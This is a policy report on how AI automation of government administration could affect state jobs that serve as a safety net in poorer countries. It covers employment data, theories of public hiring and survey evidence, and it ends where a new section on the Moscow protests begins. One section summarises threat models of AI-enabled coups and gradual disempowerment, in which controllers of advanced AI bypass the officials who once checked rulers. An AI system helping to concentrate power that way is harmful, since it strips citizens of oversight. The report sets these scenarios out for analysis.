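# Automating Government Administration Where State Jobs Serve as a Safety Net

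## State jobs in poorer countries: how many there are, who holds them and what they protect against

In many low- and middle-income countries, a state job is one of the few ways to earn a regular wage with a contract and a pension. Governments there employ teachers, nurses, police officers and clerks, and these jobs also serve as a safety net, in the broad sense that they protect household income against shocks. They support much of the educated middle class. Politicians sometimes hand them out in return for political support, a practice called patronage.

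Much of what officials do is paperwork, and artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of it. A government might use AI to serve more people with the same staff, or to employ fewer people. Where the state is the main source of secure work, job cuts could have effects well beyond the offices concerned. How far those effects reach depends on how many people the state employs and how many others live off their pay.

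Public employment here means paid work for central or local government or, where a source counts them, for state-owned firms. Public administration means the office work of government, such as records, permits, taxes, payroll and benefits, and excludes teaching, health care and policing. Administrative automation means using software, including AI, for tasks that officials used to do, whether or not anyone loses a job. E-government is the older and broader practice of running payments, tax, procurement and public services on digital systems, mostly without AI.

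### How the World Bank counts state employees

The most complete figures come from the World Bank, whose Bureaucracy Lab compiles the Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators (WWBI), a dataset on public jobs and pay. Its figures draw on 67 million observations from household and labour force surveys in 151 countries between 2000 and 2022. The Bank's 2026 report *Public Workforce Performance and Prosperity*, which rests largely on this dataset, estimates that about 400 million people work for states around the world.

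These surveys count workers by asking household members whether they had a job in the past week, who employed them and on what terms. World Bank staff then recode the answers to a common scheme. This is useful in countries with poor records, because a payroll can omit contract staff who do the same work as permanent officials, and it can include ghost workers, who are paid but either do no work or do not exist. The World Bank's *Public Sector Employment and Compensation*, a 2021 guide to assessing state payrolls, describes both problems. Interviewers also ask public and private workers the same questions, whereas a state payroll covers only public workers.

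The data have serious drawbacks for comparing countries. According to the World Bank's *Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators* (2021), the methods paper for the dataset, survey questions about contracts and insurance differ between countries, and people report their own wages. One country's latest survey may date from 2022 and another's from many years earlier. For European countries between 2004 and 2018, the team used people's industry to infer whether they worked for the state, which leaves out state-owned firms and includes some private teachers and doctors. Gaps of a few percentage points between countries therefore mean little, though many of the gaps below are much larger.

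The state's share of employment also depends on which workers are counted. The 2021 paper puts the public sector at 16% of total employment, 30% of paid employment (which excludes farmers, traders and others who work for themselves) and 37% of formal employment. In this dataset, a formal worker is a paid employee with a written contract or a benefit such as health insurance, a pension or union membership. The 2026 report puts the public sector's share of formal jobs at 38%. These figures are averages, and the public sector's share of all workers ranges from under 2% in some countries to over 44% in others.

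### Few officials, and most of the formal jobs

Governments in poor countries employ few people relative to their populations. Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain (2026), in *Do policymakers underappreciate public employment?*, give an average of 87 public employees per 1,000 people in high-income countries and 23 in low-income ones. Both work at the World Bank, where Hasnain is lead author of the 2026 report. The report's chapter summary gives ranges instead, typically 50 to 140 per 1,000 in high-income countries and often only 10 to 20 in low-income ones.

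Low-income countries average 23 public employees per 1,000 people, although many have between 10 and 20, probably because a few countries with much larger payrolls raise the average. For example, if nine countries had 15 public employees per 1,000 people and a tenth had 95, the average would be 23. A typical low-income country may well have fewer than 20, but 23 is the right figure for comparing income groups. It is about a quarter of the rich-country average, the same ratio that Hasnain gave in a World Bank interview in July 2026. For the European Union, KDZ (2026), an Austrian research centre on public administration, calculates 94.1 public employees per 1,000 inhabitants.

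A state with few employees can still account for most formal employment if there are few other formal jobs. Suppose a country has 400 workers. The state employs 23 of them. Private employers pay wages to another 77, but only 20 of these have formal jobs, with a contract or any benefits. The remaining 300 farm, trade or help in a family business. The state then employs under 6% of all workers, 23% of wage earners and 53% of formal workers.

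In the average country of Sub-Saharan Africa, the state employs less than 9% of all workers. Yet in countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or in conflict, it provides 59% of formal jobs. In India and Pakistan it provides about 60% of formal jobs, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which drew on the same dataset. The state's share of formal jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa fell from over 54% in 2000 to 22% in 2018, according to the 2021 paper. The Bank's staff attribute part of the worldwide decline to private employers offering more contracts and benefits. The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because the countries with usable surveys change from year to year.

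The World Bank concludes from the headcounts that most low- and middle-income countries have too few public workers for core functions, with acute shortages in health, education, public safety, forest management and tax collection. Fragile states have half as many police officers per person as other countries. If that is right, software in a tax office, for example, would often do work that nobody does now and would threaten few jobs.

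That inference is reasonable but has limits. A state can be short of teachers in its villages and still have more clerks than it needs in the capital. The 2021 paper treats the large number of low-skilled staff in some poor countries as a sign that public employment serves a welfare function. In low-income countries, 19% of the public workforce has only primary schooling or none, and in some cases the share is 40%. Staffing per head also doesn't measure what a government can afford. Wages already take almost half of public spending in many low- and middle-income countries, so their finance ministers may look for savings whatever the staffing ratios are.

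### Classrooms, clinics and offices

Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain report that half of all public jobs are in education, health, social security and public safety, and another 20% are in public administration. The rest includes construction, utilities and state-owned firms. Automation is likely to affect office work before teaching and hospital work, because office work is largely handling text and numbers, so the 20% in public administration matters most for this report.

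Older World Bank texts give 35% instead of a fifth because they define public administration more broadly. The 2021 paper follows an international industry classification that includes defence, police, courts and foreign affairs, although soldiers and police officers do not do office work. The 2026 report uses separate indicators for "core public administration" and public safety, according to the World Bank's *Data Analysis README*, the guide to the report's data files. The one-fifth figure is an average. Core administration made up 12% of formal public employees in Benin in 2015 and 22% in Bolivia in 2017, according to the OEC's *Sample* of the WWBI data.

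Low-income countries have, on average, 23 public employees per 1,000 inhabitants. If a fifth of them are core administrators, that is fewer than five per 1,000 inhabitants, and a programme that removed a third of those posts would directly eliminate fewer than two jobs per 1,000 inhabitants. In a rich country with 87 public employees per 1,000, the same share would be about 17 administrators.

The split by sector understates office work because it classifies employees by their employer's activity, so a hospital's payroll clerk counts as health staff. A review of Serbia's executive branch found that a third of all positions were internal support, such as personnel, procurement, finance and legal services. Women hold half of the public sector's clerical posts but only 34% of the managerial ones, and clerical tasks are the obvious place to start automating. Automating ministries may therefore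 affect women more than one would expect from their 38% share of the workforce in public administration, broadly defined. Their share is 64% in education and 70% in health. AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, indicates how much clerical work AI could take over, but it is not a forecast of job loss.

### What the job insures

State jobs pay better, on average, than comparable private ones. The wage premium, meaning how much more a state employee earns than a similar private worker, is 21% when the comparison is with all private wage earners and 9% when it is with formal private employees only. The Bank's researchers estimate it by regression:

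log(weekly wage) = a + b × Public + controls

Here Public equals 1 for a state employee and 0 for anyone else, and the controls are age, education, sex and urban or rural residence. The premium in per cent is 100 × (e^b − 1), so a coefficient b of 0.19 means a premium of about 21%. The method cannot correct for differences in ability or in preference for job security. The wage data also leave out allowances, which can be large. In Cameroon, payments for attending meetings have equalled officials' base salaries.

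The public-sector pay premium varies by occupation, sex and region. In the 2021 estimates, clerks earned 6% more than formal private workers in similar occupations and the least skilled earned 9% more, while managers, professionals and technicians earned slightly less. So the people who would lose the most pay by moving to a private employer include many in the routine office jobs that software could do. The premium over private workers in general was 29% for women and 14% for men. Measured against all private wage earners, it was 36% in Sub-Saharan Africa but only 6% in the Middle East and North Africa, where state jobs must attract people mostly for reasons other than base pay.

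State jobs offer more security than private ones. Public employees are much more likely to have a contract, a pension and health insurance. *The Evolution of the Structure of Employment and Job Quality in Jordan* (Assaad and Khraise, 2026) uses household surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2025 to compare types of jobs. Virtually every Jordanian in a public job has social security, compared with nearly two-thirds of all Jordanian workers. Hardly any public employees have irregular or seasonal work, compared with 30% of people in informal jobs outside fixed workplaces. Public employees are also less likely to work long hours. Some 22% work 49 hours a week or more, compared with 38% of formal private employees and 51% of informal private employees in shops and workshops.

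One salary also tends to support several people. Only about 26% of Jordanian citizens aged 15 and over have a job, so there are nearly three adults without a job for each one who has one, not counting children. This average does not show who lives with whom, but it explains why the loss of a secure wage can affect parents, siblings and cousins who never worked for the state.

State jobs protect their holders only in part. Governments short of cash pay salaries late. Community teachers in Chad once waited ten months for theirs, and half of newly hired kindergarten teachers in the Philippines were paid late. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the state could not finance pensions, so many officials of retirement age stayed on the payroll and drew wages instead.

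Most workers in poor countries are self-employed or informal, so state jobs do not directly protect them. Public employees are on average four years older than private wage earners, and 47% have a tertiary degree, compared with 21% in the private sector. Women hold 46% of public jobs and 33% of private ones worldwide, but only 27% of public jobs in South Asia and 29% in the Middle East and North Africa. In Jordan, 41% of working citizens have a public job, compared with fewer than 1% of working foreigners, many of whom are Syrian refugees.

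Connections matter as well as qualifications in getting a state job. About 30% of public workers in Armenia, Ethiopia and Uruguay, 45% in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and over 70% of health workers in Mali and Madagascar got their posts without any competition. This leaves room for patronage but does not prove it, since a ministry may just have needed to hire quickly. Jordan offers a clearer case. *Public sector employment in MENA*, a column from the Economic Research Forum, reports that 29% of the country's public employees live in rural areas, more than three times the share among private wage workers. The monarchy has long favoured the rural Transjordanian population, its traditional base, with state posts. Theories differ on why governments hire in this way and on what such governments would do with labour-saving software.

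### People in post and people still waiting

Reports of AI "replacing civil servants" fail to distinguish existing employees from future recruits, whose prospects differ. Many existing employees have legal protection against dismissal, pension rights and a union, although contract staff often have none of these. Future recruits are people who would have got a state job under the old pattern of hiring. They are students, recent graduates, and those in the job queue, who stay out of work or study for examinations while they wait for a post.

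A government can shrink its workforce through retrenchment or attrition. Retrenchment means dismissing existing employees or paying them to leave. Attrition means not replacing those who retire or leave, so it affects people who would otherwise have been hired. Attrition is slow, but it can greatly reduce staff numbers over a decade. The World Bank reported in 2021 that 30% of Romania's public employees would be nearing retirement within ten years. A government in that position could lose almost a third of its staff without dismissing anyone, and software that did the departing officials' work would make this much easier.

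If a government cut jobs through attrition, a survey of public employees would show an ageing workforce with steady pay and few complaints. The people who would otherwise have been hired would be unemployed, in worse jobs or abroad, and statistics would not identify them as having lost a state post. In Jordan, public employment growth among citizens slowed without AI, from 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2016 to 1.4% a year between 2016 and 2025. Formal private jobs grew by 5.3% a year in the later period, so some of those who missed a state job may have found a decent alternative, but many did not. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, reports that 27% of Jordan's unemployed had been out of work for more than five years (IGC, 2026).

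More than a billion people in developing countries will reach working age over the next 10 to 15 years, while the public sector employs 400 million people worldwide.

### Three things "destabilise" can mean

Discussions of jobs and stability often mix up three outcomes that have little in common. The first is mass protest, meaning strikes, marches or riots large enough to disrupt ordinary life. A government can survive a great deal of it. The second is the fall of a government or regime, which includes both leaders losing power under pressure and the replacement of the system they ruled through. The third is slower social damage, which is the least visible and does not happen on a particular date. Graduates spend years without work, lose skills, put off marriage or leave the country, and there may be no protests. The long-term unemployment in Jordan is an example of this, whatever its causes.

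Keeping these apart matters when weighing evidence, because a policy can cause one without the others. The World Bank's 2021 methods paper describes public employment as the core of a formal or implicit political settlement in many low- and middle-income countries, and adds that the wage bill has immediate consequences for stability, peace and security. The claim is plausible, particularly for fragile states, but the Bank's staff offer it as a reason for collecting the data, and a count of jobs and wages alone cannot test it.

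### A small payroll and a large one

Mozambique roughly fits the case of a low-income state with few officials. It had 357,000 public employees in 2023, and public employment amounted to 3.9% of the working-age population in 2022, according to a World Bank study reported by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). The Bank judged this public sector "not oversized" for the region. Even so, the wage bill grew from under 5% of national income in 2000 to 15% in 2023. It rose by 40% between 2021 and 2022 alone, when a new salary scale came in, much more because of higher pay than because of extra staff. In such a country AI could remove only a small number of administrative posts, and the savings would be modest unless the state also changed what it pays. Those few posts would still be a large part of the secure work open to educated people.

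The other is a middle-income state with a large payroll, and Jordan is the natural model. Its public sector provides 37% of all jobs. Since 26% of adult citizens work, and 41% of those have a public-sector job, roughly one adult Jordanian in nine is a public employee. Public administration and defence together employ more citizens than any other sector, particularly men, while more than half of employed women work in education, health and social work. A hiring freeze in the ministries would affect a broad section of society, and public employees come from poor households as well as rich ones.

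The Jordanian picture does not hold across the whole Middle East and North Africa. In the seven countries of the region that the Economic Research Forum column covers, the public sector averaged 26% of total employment, 11 percentage points above the average for the other 108 countries in the data. The share was more than twice the global average in Jordan and Djibouti, but far below it in Lebanon and Morocco. According to the World Bank (2025), the private sector now employs more than 80% of the workforce in Egypt, despite the country's reputation for an enormous bureaucracy.

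## Why governments hire, and what each theory predicts about automation

Two governments with payrolls of the same size can have hired for different reasons, and those reasons matter once software can do some of the work. A government that hires clerks to process forms will want fewer of them when software does the processing, but one that hires them to keep their families from protesting may care little about what work they do and keep them anyway. Scholars have offered four main explanations for government hiring: insurance, patronage, a bargain between autocrats and citizens, and administrative need. Most states probably hire for a mixture of these reasons, but each implies something different about which jobs would survive automation.

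### Insurance against a volatile economy

A country that depends on copper or coffee exports can lose a large part of its income when the world price falls. Its households cannot easily insure one another, because the same shock hits nearly all of them at once. In *What Drives Public Employment?* (1997), the economist Dani Rodrik proposed that governments partly insure households against these shocks by providing secure jobs. His explanation differs from the usual complaint that payrolls in poor countries are too large because politicians use jobs to hand out public money.

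Kahn (2002), in *The Impact of Wage-Setting Institutions on the Incidence of Public Employment*, sets out how the argument works. Private work goes up and down with the world economy, while employment and output in the public sector stay fixed. Voters dislike risk, so the more exposed a country is, the larger the government they want. Rodrik measured exposure as

external risk = σ × (imports + exports) / GDP

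where σ is the standard deviation of changes in the country's terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to its imports. Suppose σ is 0.10 in two countries. If trade equals 80% of national income in one and 30% in the other, their risk scores are 0.08 and 0.03, and Rodrik's theory implies that the first should have more state employees, other things equal.

He found this in a sample of rich and poor countries. The more exposed countries had more government employees, and their government consumption had grown faster. The link held when he allowed for the rival explanation that politicians hire to distribute money.

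The link between trade and government size is still a correlation between countries, and small countries may account for some of it. Alesina and Wacziarg (1998), in *Openness, country size and government*, showed that smaller countries both trade more and spend a larger share of national income on government. A small state needs a tax office and a foreign ministry just as a large one does, but has fewer people to share the cost. This is a serious objection, but some later tests that hold country size constant still find a link between trade and government spending. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* raises a bigger problem for this report. It proposes that trade goes with bigger government only where export prices are volatile and the country is democratic. Many of the states that use jobs as a safety net are not democratic, and their rulers have less reason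 to give voters the insurance they want.

Rodrik's model treats all voters alike, as Kahn points out, whereas state jobs in poor countries go mainly to the educated, so the insurance mainly covers them. The government is also exposed to the same shocks as the people it insures. In a copper-exporting country, a fall in the copper price reduces the government's revenue, and it may start paying wages late.

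If the insurance theory is right, a clerk's post is valuable because it is safe, so the government still has a reason to employ the clerk when software can do the clerk's tasks. It would keep its staff, or cut them only after setting up some other protection, such as unemployment benefit. It might even hire more people if AI made private work less secure. Kahn's study of 17 rich countries between 1960 and 1996 gives some support to this. Where centralised union bargaining covered more workers, the state employed a larger share of them. The effect was stronger for women and for younger and older men, the groups that such bargaining tends to shut out of private jobs. The state seems to have acted partly as an employer of last resort. Kahn is careful about this reading, because public employees also earned a smaller wage premium in the more unionised countries, which would have made them cheaper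 to hire. Poor countries have far less money to employ people as a form of protection.

### Why a job can buy more than cash

Paying a clerk the government doesn't need looks like a wasteful way to give someone money, so economists have wondered why politicians don't just hand out cash. Robinson and Verdier's *The Political Economy of Clientelism* attributes this to the difficulty of enforcing political promises. Suppose a candidate promises a village cash after the election in return for its votes. No court will enforce the deal, and once in office the candidate would rather keep the money. The villagers know this, so the promise wins few votes. If the candidate pays before the election, the villagers can take the money and vote as they like.

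A job avoids part of the problem. An employer who can't watch a worker all day has to pay somewhat more than the worker could earn elsewhere, so that the worker has something to lose by shirking. Economists call the extra pay a rent. If the politician needs the work done after the election, hiring the supporter and paying the rent is in the politician's own interest, which makes the promise believable. A job is also selective, since a politician can give it to one person and refuse it to the neighbour, which is hard to do with a road. It is also reversible, so a supporter who would lose the post under the other party has a reason to want the incumbent to keep winning elections.

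A promised job is credible only while the politician wants a person to do the work. If a post costs 100 and produces work worth 110, the politician gains 10 after the election by keeping the promise. If software can do the same work for 20, the politician gains 90 by breaking the promise and automating the work, and an offer of a job becomes as hard to believe as an offer of cash. Robinson and Verdier were not writing about automation, but this follows fairly directly from their argument. Cheap automation could therefore weaken patronage even under politicians who want to continue it. Those politicians would then have a motive to keep procedures on paper, because a clerk's job is a credible reward when the office can't do without the clerk.

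Politicians could also protect the promise by making officials legally hard to dismiss, but then the jobs would no longer be reversible. An official with tenure keeps the post whoever wins, and so has less reason to campaign for anyone. Robinson and Verdier's theory therefore fits contract staff, and countries where a new government can dismiss the old one's appointees, better than it fits a protected civil service.

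The theory also applies to the savings from automation. In a 2006 model of politicians who buy support with state jobs, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier concluded that a lasting boom in natural resources raises public employment and lowers private employment. In *Political foundations of the resource curse* (2008), they got the same results from a simpler version. Software saves much less money than an oil boom brings in, but a government with the same motives might spend it the same way, on new posts in another ministry.

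### Jobs in exchange for political quiet

Patronage rewards particular supporters, whereas in the theory of the authoritarian bargain the population at large gives up political rights in return for economic security. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) turns this old idea into a small model and tests it.

In the model a ruler controls an amount of money R, passes S of it to N citizens, and chooses a policy x. The ruler likes money and has a preferred policy. Citizens like money too, but prefer a different policy. If they revolt they succeed with probability q. The ruler then solves this problem:

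maximise u(R − S) + v(x)

subject to

U(S/N) + V(x) ≥ q × [U(R/N) + 1] + (1 − q) × V(ruler's preferred policy)

Here u and v measure the ruler's satisfaction with money and policy, and U and V measure the citizens'. The left side of the constraint is what a citizen gets by accepting the regime, and the right side is what a citizen can expect from revolt. If the revolt succeeds, the citizens divide all the money and set their favourite policy, which counts as 1. If it fails, they get no money and the ruler's favourite policy. The ruler concedes just enough money or policy to make revolt not worth trying.

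The theory predicts that transfers rise when the ruler has more money, but the effect on political rights is uncertain. A larger population lowers transfers because each unit of money buys less contentment. A better chance of successful revolt raises both transfers and political rights.

Desai and colleagues tested this on up to 80 non-democracies between 1975 and 1999. They counted every state below a fairly high score on a standard democracy index as a non-democracy, so the sample includes many countries with flawed elections. As the theory implies, governments with more non-tax revenue, such as profits from state companies, spent more on welfare and allowed fewer political rights. But regimes that faced more instability spent less on welfare and allowed more rights, whereas the model predicts that both rise. The bargain also tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships.

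The test most relevant to state jobs replaced welfare spending with public-sector wages per person. The results mostly had the same signs but were weaker. A 10% rise in non-tax revenue went with about 1.5% more public wages per person, compared with 2% more welfare spending, and non-tax revenue no longer had a detectable link with political rights. The wage figures also include soldiers in most developing countries, so part of the pattern may come from military budgets. These results modestly support the idea that autocrats use the public payroll to keep people quiet, but they cover total wages, which can rise through higher pay without any new jobs.

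In the model, S can take any form because citizens care how much they get. A ruler could therefore automate an office and pay its former staff a pension, or give everyone a subsidy, and the bargain would hold. The bargain would fail if the ruler kept the savings. The model implies that citizens' claims grow with the savings, because a successful revolt gains more when the state is richer.

Ali and Elbadawi (2012), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries*, built a version in which the transfer has to be a job. The ruler receives R from oil and hires L citizens at wage w out of a population of N. The citizens draw lots for the posts, so each expects wL/N. Revolt offers each of them qR/N. To prevent it the ruler must hire at least

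L = qR / w

With R at 1,000, w at 10 and q at 0.3, the model gives 30 posts. Officials in this model produce nothing, so software has no work to take over, but automation could still change the number of posts by changing these values. If it added 100 to the ruler's money, the number would rise to 33. If it also lowered the chance of a successful revolt to 0.2, perhaps because officials could no longer paralyse the government by striking, the number would fall to 22.

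The model's prediction that rulers hire depends on an assumed dislike of risk, because the ruler's expected income is exactly the same from hiring L people as from hiring nobody and risking revolt. Ali and Elbadawi also add repression as an alternative to jobs, and argue that rulers with much oil per citizen will mostly hire while rulers with less will mostly repress. Their comparison of Arab oil states fits this argument. Between 2000 and 2007 the median Gulf monarchy earned about $11,900 per person a year from oil, over 20 times as much as the median populous Arab oil state, and spent about 15 times as much per person on public wages. On an index of repression from 0 (most repressive) to 8 (least), the Gulf monarchies scored 6.1 and the populous states 2.8. Two small groups of countries that differ in many other ways can't prove the theory. But if it is roughly right, a poor and populous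 autocracy that automates may spend the savings on police, and AI surveillance would make that option cheaper.

Ali and Elbadawi also dispute Rodrik's insurance theory for these countries. Oil exporters are very open to trade and have large government payrolls, a combination his theory predicts. But most are autocracies, and Ali and Elbadawi attribute the payrolls to rulers' fear of revolt.

### Hiring because there is work to do

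Governments also hire people because someone has to register births and assess taxes. On this view, the payroll grows with population, income and the range of services that citizens expect. In Desai and colleagues' data, countries with 10% more income per person spent about 6.5% more per person on public wages. This fits the need theory, but it fits equally well with the idea that richer governments can afford more.

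If need drives hiring, automation cuts posts only where the amount of work is fixed. For example, a permit office might have ten clerks who each handle 100 applications a year. If software doubles that to 200 and the public files 1,000 applications, five clerks are enough. But if 2,500 people want a permit and most have given up because of the queue, ten clerks with software can handle only 2,000, and the office has work for two or three more. Given the staff shortages the World Bank reports, many offices in low-income states are probably in this second position.

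The theory also implies that staff numbers should fall when the work dries up, but governments often find it hard to cut staff. Post offices, for example, lost much of their letter traffic to email, and in some countries no parcel boom replaced it. In *AI and the Future of Government*, Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan (2024) draw on conversations with officials who had to manage such services as demand fell. They expect AI to affect the public workforce much more dramatically than email affected the post.

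### One post, in numbers

A hypothetical post shows how these motives combine. It costs the government 100 a year. The official who holds it does administrative work worth 60 and brings the ruler political support worth p, in the same units. Software can do the same work for 20.

| Choice | Value gained | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the official, no software | 60 + p | 100 | p − 40 |
| Automate and dismiss | 60 | 20 | 40 |
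| Automate, dismiss and buy the same support with cash c | 60 + p | 20 + c | 40 + p − c |
| Automate and move the official to new work worth v | 60 + v + p | 120 | p + v − 60 |

Without software, abolishing the post would net zero, so the ruler keeps the official if p is above 40. With software, dismissal nets 40, so the ruler dismisses the official if p is below 80. Software therefore doubles the political support a post must bring in to survive. It puts at risk officials whose support is worth between 40 and 80, whom the ruler would otherwise have kept. An official whose support is worth 90 is safe, however good the software.

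Moving the official to other work is better than leaving things as they are if the new work is worth more than 20, and better than dismissal if p and v together exceed 100. A state with too few tax inspectors may well have such work, if a filing clerk can learn to do it.

Paying the official cash is better for the ruler than keeping the unautomated post if the same support costs less than 80. The cost depends on what the official can earn elsewhere. If the whole 100 is wages and includes the average premium of 21%, the official could earn roughly 83 in a private job. A payment of 17 would make up the difference, and even with something added for the lost security, the total would be well below 80. If no private job is available, the official loses up to 100, and cash that fully replaces the post costs more than the ruler saves by automating.

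Robinson and Verdier explain why even a generous payment may fail to buy support. The official may doubt that the government will keep paying after the next election or budget. If the payment is a legal entitlement that any government would honour, the official has no reason to back this one. A secure pension can keep officials content, but a ruler who wants their active support must offer something that a rival would take away. Trials of cash and other substitutes can more easily test whether recipients are content than whether they would actively support the ruler.

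In practice, nobody observes the p in this example, although surveys of officials' loyalty give a rough idea of it. Its value also depends on how many people the government dismisses at once, because ten thousand angry clerks, unlike one, may be able to organise a strike. The costs and benefits also fall on different people, since the finance ministry pays the 100 while a minister or local party boss benefits from p. The ministry may therefore favour software that the minister or party boss sees as a threat, and which of them decides may matter more than the calculation itself.

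### A post that nobody holds yet

Now suppose the official retires. The calculation at first looks unchanged. Hiring a successor nets p − 40, while automating the work and leaving the post empty nets 40, so the ruler leaves it empty if the successor's support would be worth less than 80.

But dismissing an official brings losses that leaving a post empty does not. Say p is 50, severance pay comes to 20 a year when spread over time, and the anger of the official, the union and the family is as bad for the ruler as losing another 15. Dismissal then nets only 5, while keeping the official nets 10, so the official stays. Once the post is vacant, leaving it empty nets the full 40 and hiring nets 10. The ruler therefore keeps every official but replaces none who leave. In general, the better the law protects existing staff, the more of the adjustment falls on people who would otherwise have been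 hired.

This assumes that the successor's support is worth the same as the retiring official's. The need theory gives p no weight in either case, but under the patronage theory a vacancy may be worth more than an occupied post, because the politician can still promise it, perhaps to fifty people at once, while an official with tenure has already received the reward. A patronage politician would then fill vacancies first and resist a hiring freeze harder than anything else.

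The authoritarian bargain supports the same conclusion, if one accepts Ali and Elbadawi's account of how it works over time. In what they describe as a more realistic version of their model, the state offers jobs to a new group of citizens each period, and citizens without one decide whether to revolt based on their chance of getting one later. A hiring freeze does not harm existing officials, who keep their posts, but it cuts that chance to zero for everyone still waiting. On this account, the danger of attrition comes from young people waiting for jobs, and a ruler who watches only for strikes by officials would miss it.

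The insurance theory's prediction is less clear. Leaving a post empty removes a protection that nobody yet had, so voters may hardly notice in good years. They would notice in a slump, when private jobs disappear and the state has stopped hiring.

### The worry about displacement, and the opposite worry

Peixoto and colleagues were among the first to argue that AI might hit public employees harder than private ones. First, estimates of AI's effect on jobs pointed to clerical and compliance work and to jobs that need a university education, and public administration has a lot of both. Second, legal rules and political resistance make it harder for governments than for firms to shed or retrain staff. They warned that badly handled disruption in the civil service could erode the legitimacy of the state and push citizens towards populist or authoritarian leaders, though they thought it might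 also prompt democratic reform. They predicted how AI might cause these effects but did not estimate how many posts would go or how much unrest would follow. Their second reason also weakens their first, since a government that can't dismiss people will not displace them quickly.

Peixoto and colleagues worry about what happens to a state that sheds its officials, but other writers worry about a ruler who succeeds in governing without them. Their reasoning has five steps when applied to public administration.

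1. A ruler needs officials, because somebody has to collect the taxes, keep the registers and carry out orders.
2. Officials can therefore get in the way. They can refuse an order, leak it or go slow.
3. For the same reason the ruler has to share income with them, through pay and pensions, and has to fund the schools that train their successors.
4. AI becomes good enough to do most of this work.
5. The AI obeys whoever controls it, and nothing else takes over the officials' role as a check.

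If all five hold, automation leaves the ruler with fewer limits and less reason to share. The formula L = qR / w leads to the same conclusion, because a revolt is less likely to succeed against a ruler whom officials can't obstruct, so the ruler needs fewer jobs to prevent one.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole economies. A rentier state lives off oil or minerals instead of taxes, and it often neglects its citizens because it does not need their work. The paper compares this to governments and firms that earn their income from AI, and argues that they would have the same incentive to stop investing in people.

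The oil states also supply the best objection, which is that a ruler who does not need people's work may still fear their anger and share a great deal with them. Kuwait's rulers needed their citizens' labour about as little as any government ever has, yet the state employed 91% of working nationals between 1985 and 1992, according to figures that Ali and Elbadawi cite. Desai and colleagues found that more non-tax revenue went with more welfare spending but fewer political rights, which suggests that citizens of such states do lose political power. In the populous oil states, the money per person was too small to buy everyone off, and repression was heavier. A poor country that saves a little by automating clerical jobs would resemble these states more than Kuwait.

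Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* also concerns projects that aim to automate all work, a much larger change than adopting office software. A government that automates its records office still needs farmers, traders and firms to tax. In *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Drago discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down, as a barrier to automation. Government offices rely on a good deal of it, such as knowing which village head settles land disputes. This reliance slows the fourth step more than it blocks it.

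*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they can't run without human participation. As AI gradually replaces people, they lose this influence, even if no ruler is greedy and nobody intends it. One objection is that governments already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, who do well in many democracies because they vote. The argument therefore depends on whether votes and laws still constrain governments once people have lost their economic importance. Citizens have less protection where elections are not free. But a low-income state that automated the work of all its few core administrators would still depend on its teachers, nurses and police.

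*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about sudden seizures of power. In the past, anyone who wanted to take over a state needed the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. A small group in control of advanced AI might not need them. This argument applies less well to administrative automation, because payroll clerks seldom stop coups. Soldiers, judges and senior civil servants sometimes do, and software for permits does not replace them. Clerks matter more in preventing slower abuses. A registrar can quietly fail to strike opponents off the voters' roll, and a benefits officer can keep paying a family that has fallen out of favour. With a central system, a single command can remove the opponents or stop the payments.

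The second step of this chain is weakest where patronage is strongest, because officials chosen for their loyalty were never much of a check. Software also makes a government dependent on whoever builds, hosts and repairs it, and in a poor country that will often be a foreign supplier that can refuse an order or withdraw the service. Peixoto and colleagues also cite a 2016 World Bank finding that fewer than 20% of digital government projects fully achieve their aims. AI has improved a great deal since then, but ministries' ability to run projects has not improved with it, and a ruler who dismissed the officials before the system worked would be unable to collect taxes.

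The dangers of displacement and of unchecked rulers are also greatest at different times. Officials check a ruler's power if they could bring down the government for dismissing them, so a ruler who has escaped that check has little to fear from dismissing them. The riskiest moment for the ruler probably comes in between, when software has made many clerks redundant but the government still relies on soldiers, police officers and the remaining officials, some of whom are the clerks' relatives.

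## What surveys and cross-country statistics show about state employees and stability

The hypothetical ruler in the previous section kept an official whose political support was worth more than the savings from software. Researchers can roughly estimate that support by comparing the politics of state employees with those of similar people in private jobs, or by comparing years when governments cut spending with years when they did not. Researchers don't control who holds a state job or when a government makes cuts, so something else may explain the differences they find.

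### Educated state employees under autocracy

Many political scientists have expected a growing middle class to push for democracy. Rosenfeld's *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy* (2020) tests whether this holds when the middle class works for the state. It uses the Life in Transition Survey, which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ran in 27 post-communist countries in 2006. The survey asked people for their views on democracy and which jobs they had held since 1989. Rosenfeld counted as middle class anyone with some higher education and a white-collar job, whatever their income.

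Across these countries, middle-class people supported democracy more than others did, but under authoritarian governments this was true only of those in private jobs. A career in the state sector was associated with lower support, especially among professionals. The result held under other definitions of the middle class and of support for democracy. Rosenfeld also ruled out other explanations, such as a communist upbringing, views on redistribution, and state employees hiding their opinions from interviewers.

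In Kempf's podcast interview *Middle Class Support for Autocracies* (2021), Rosenfeld attributed this caution mainly to material interests. Many state professionals have few potential private employers. Belarus had no private hospitals as recently as 2016, and in Russia about 6.5% of hospitals were private. A new government might give state posts to its own supporters, and officials who live partly on bribes could lose that income under the rule of law. State jobs pay more than private ones on average worldwide, but in this region their official pay was often lower, so these employees were mostly protecting their job security and informal income.

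This is roughly what the theory of the authoritarian bargain predicts, but it also means that much of the support depends on the job. Barnes (2024), reviewing Rosenfeld's 2021 book *The Autocratic Middle Class*, praised its evidence but warned against concluding that every state professional backs autocracy or that every private-sector one wants democracy. The evidence also comes entirely from post-communist countries, where the state had recently owned almost everything. Many of the countries where a state job is now a safety net have a different history.

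### Who stayed away from the Moscow protests

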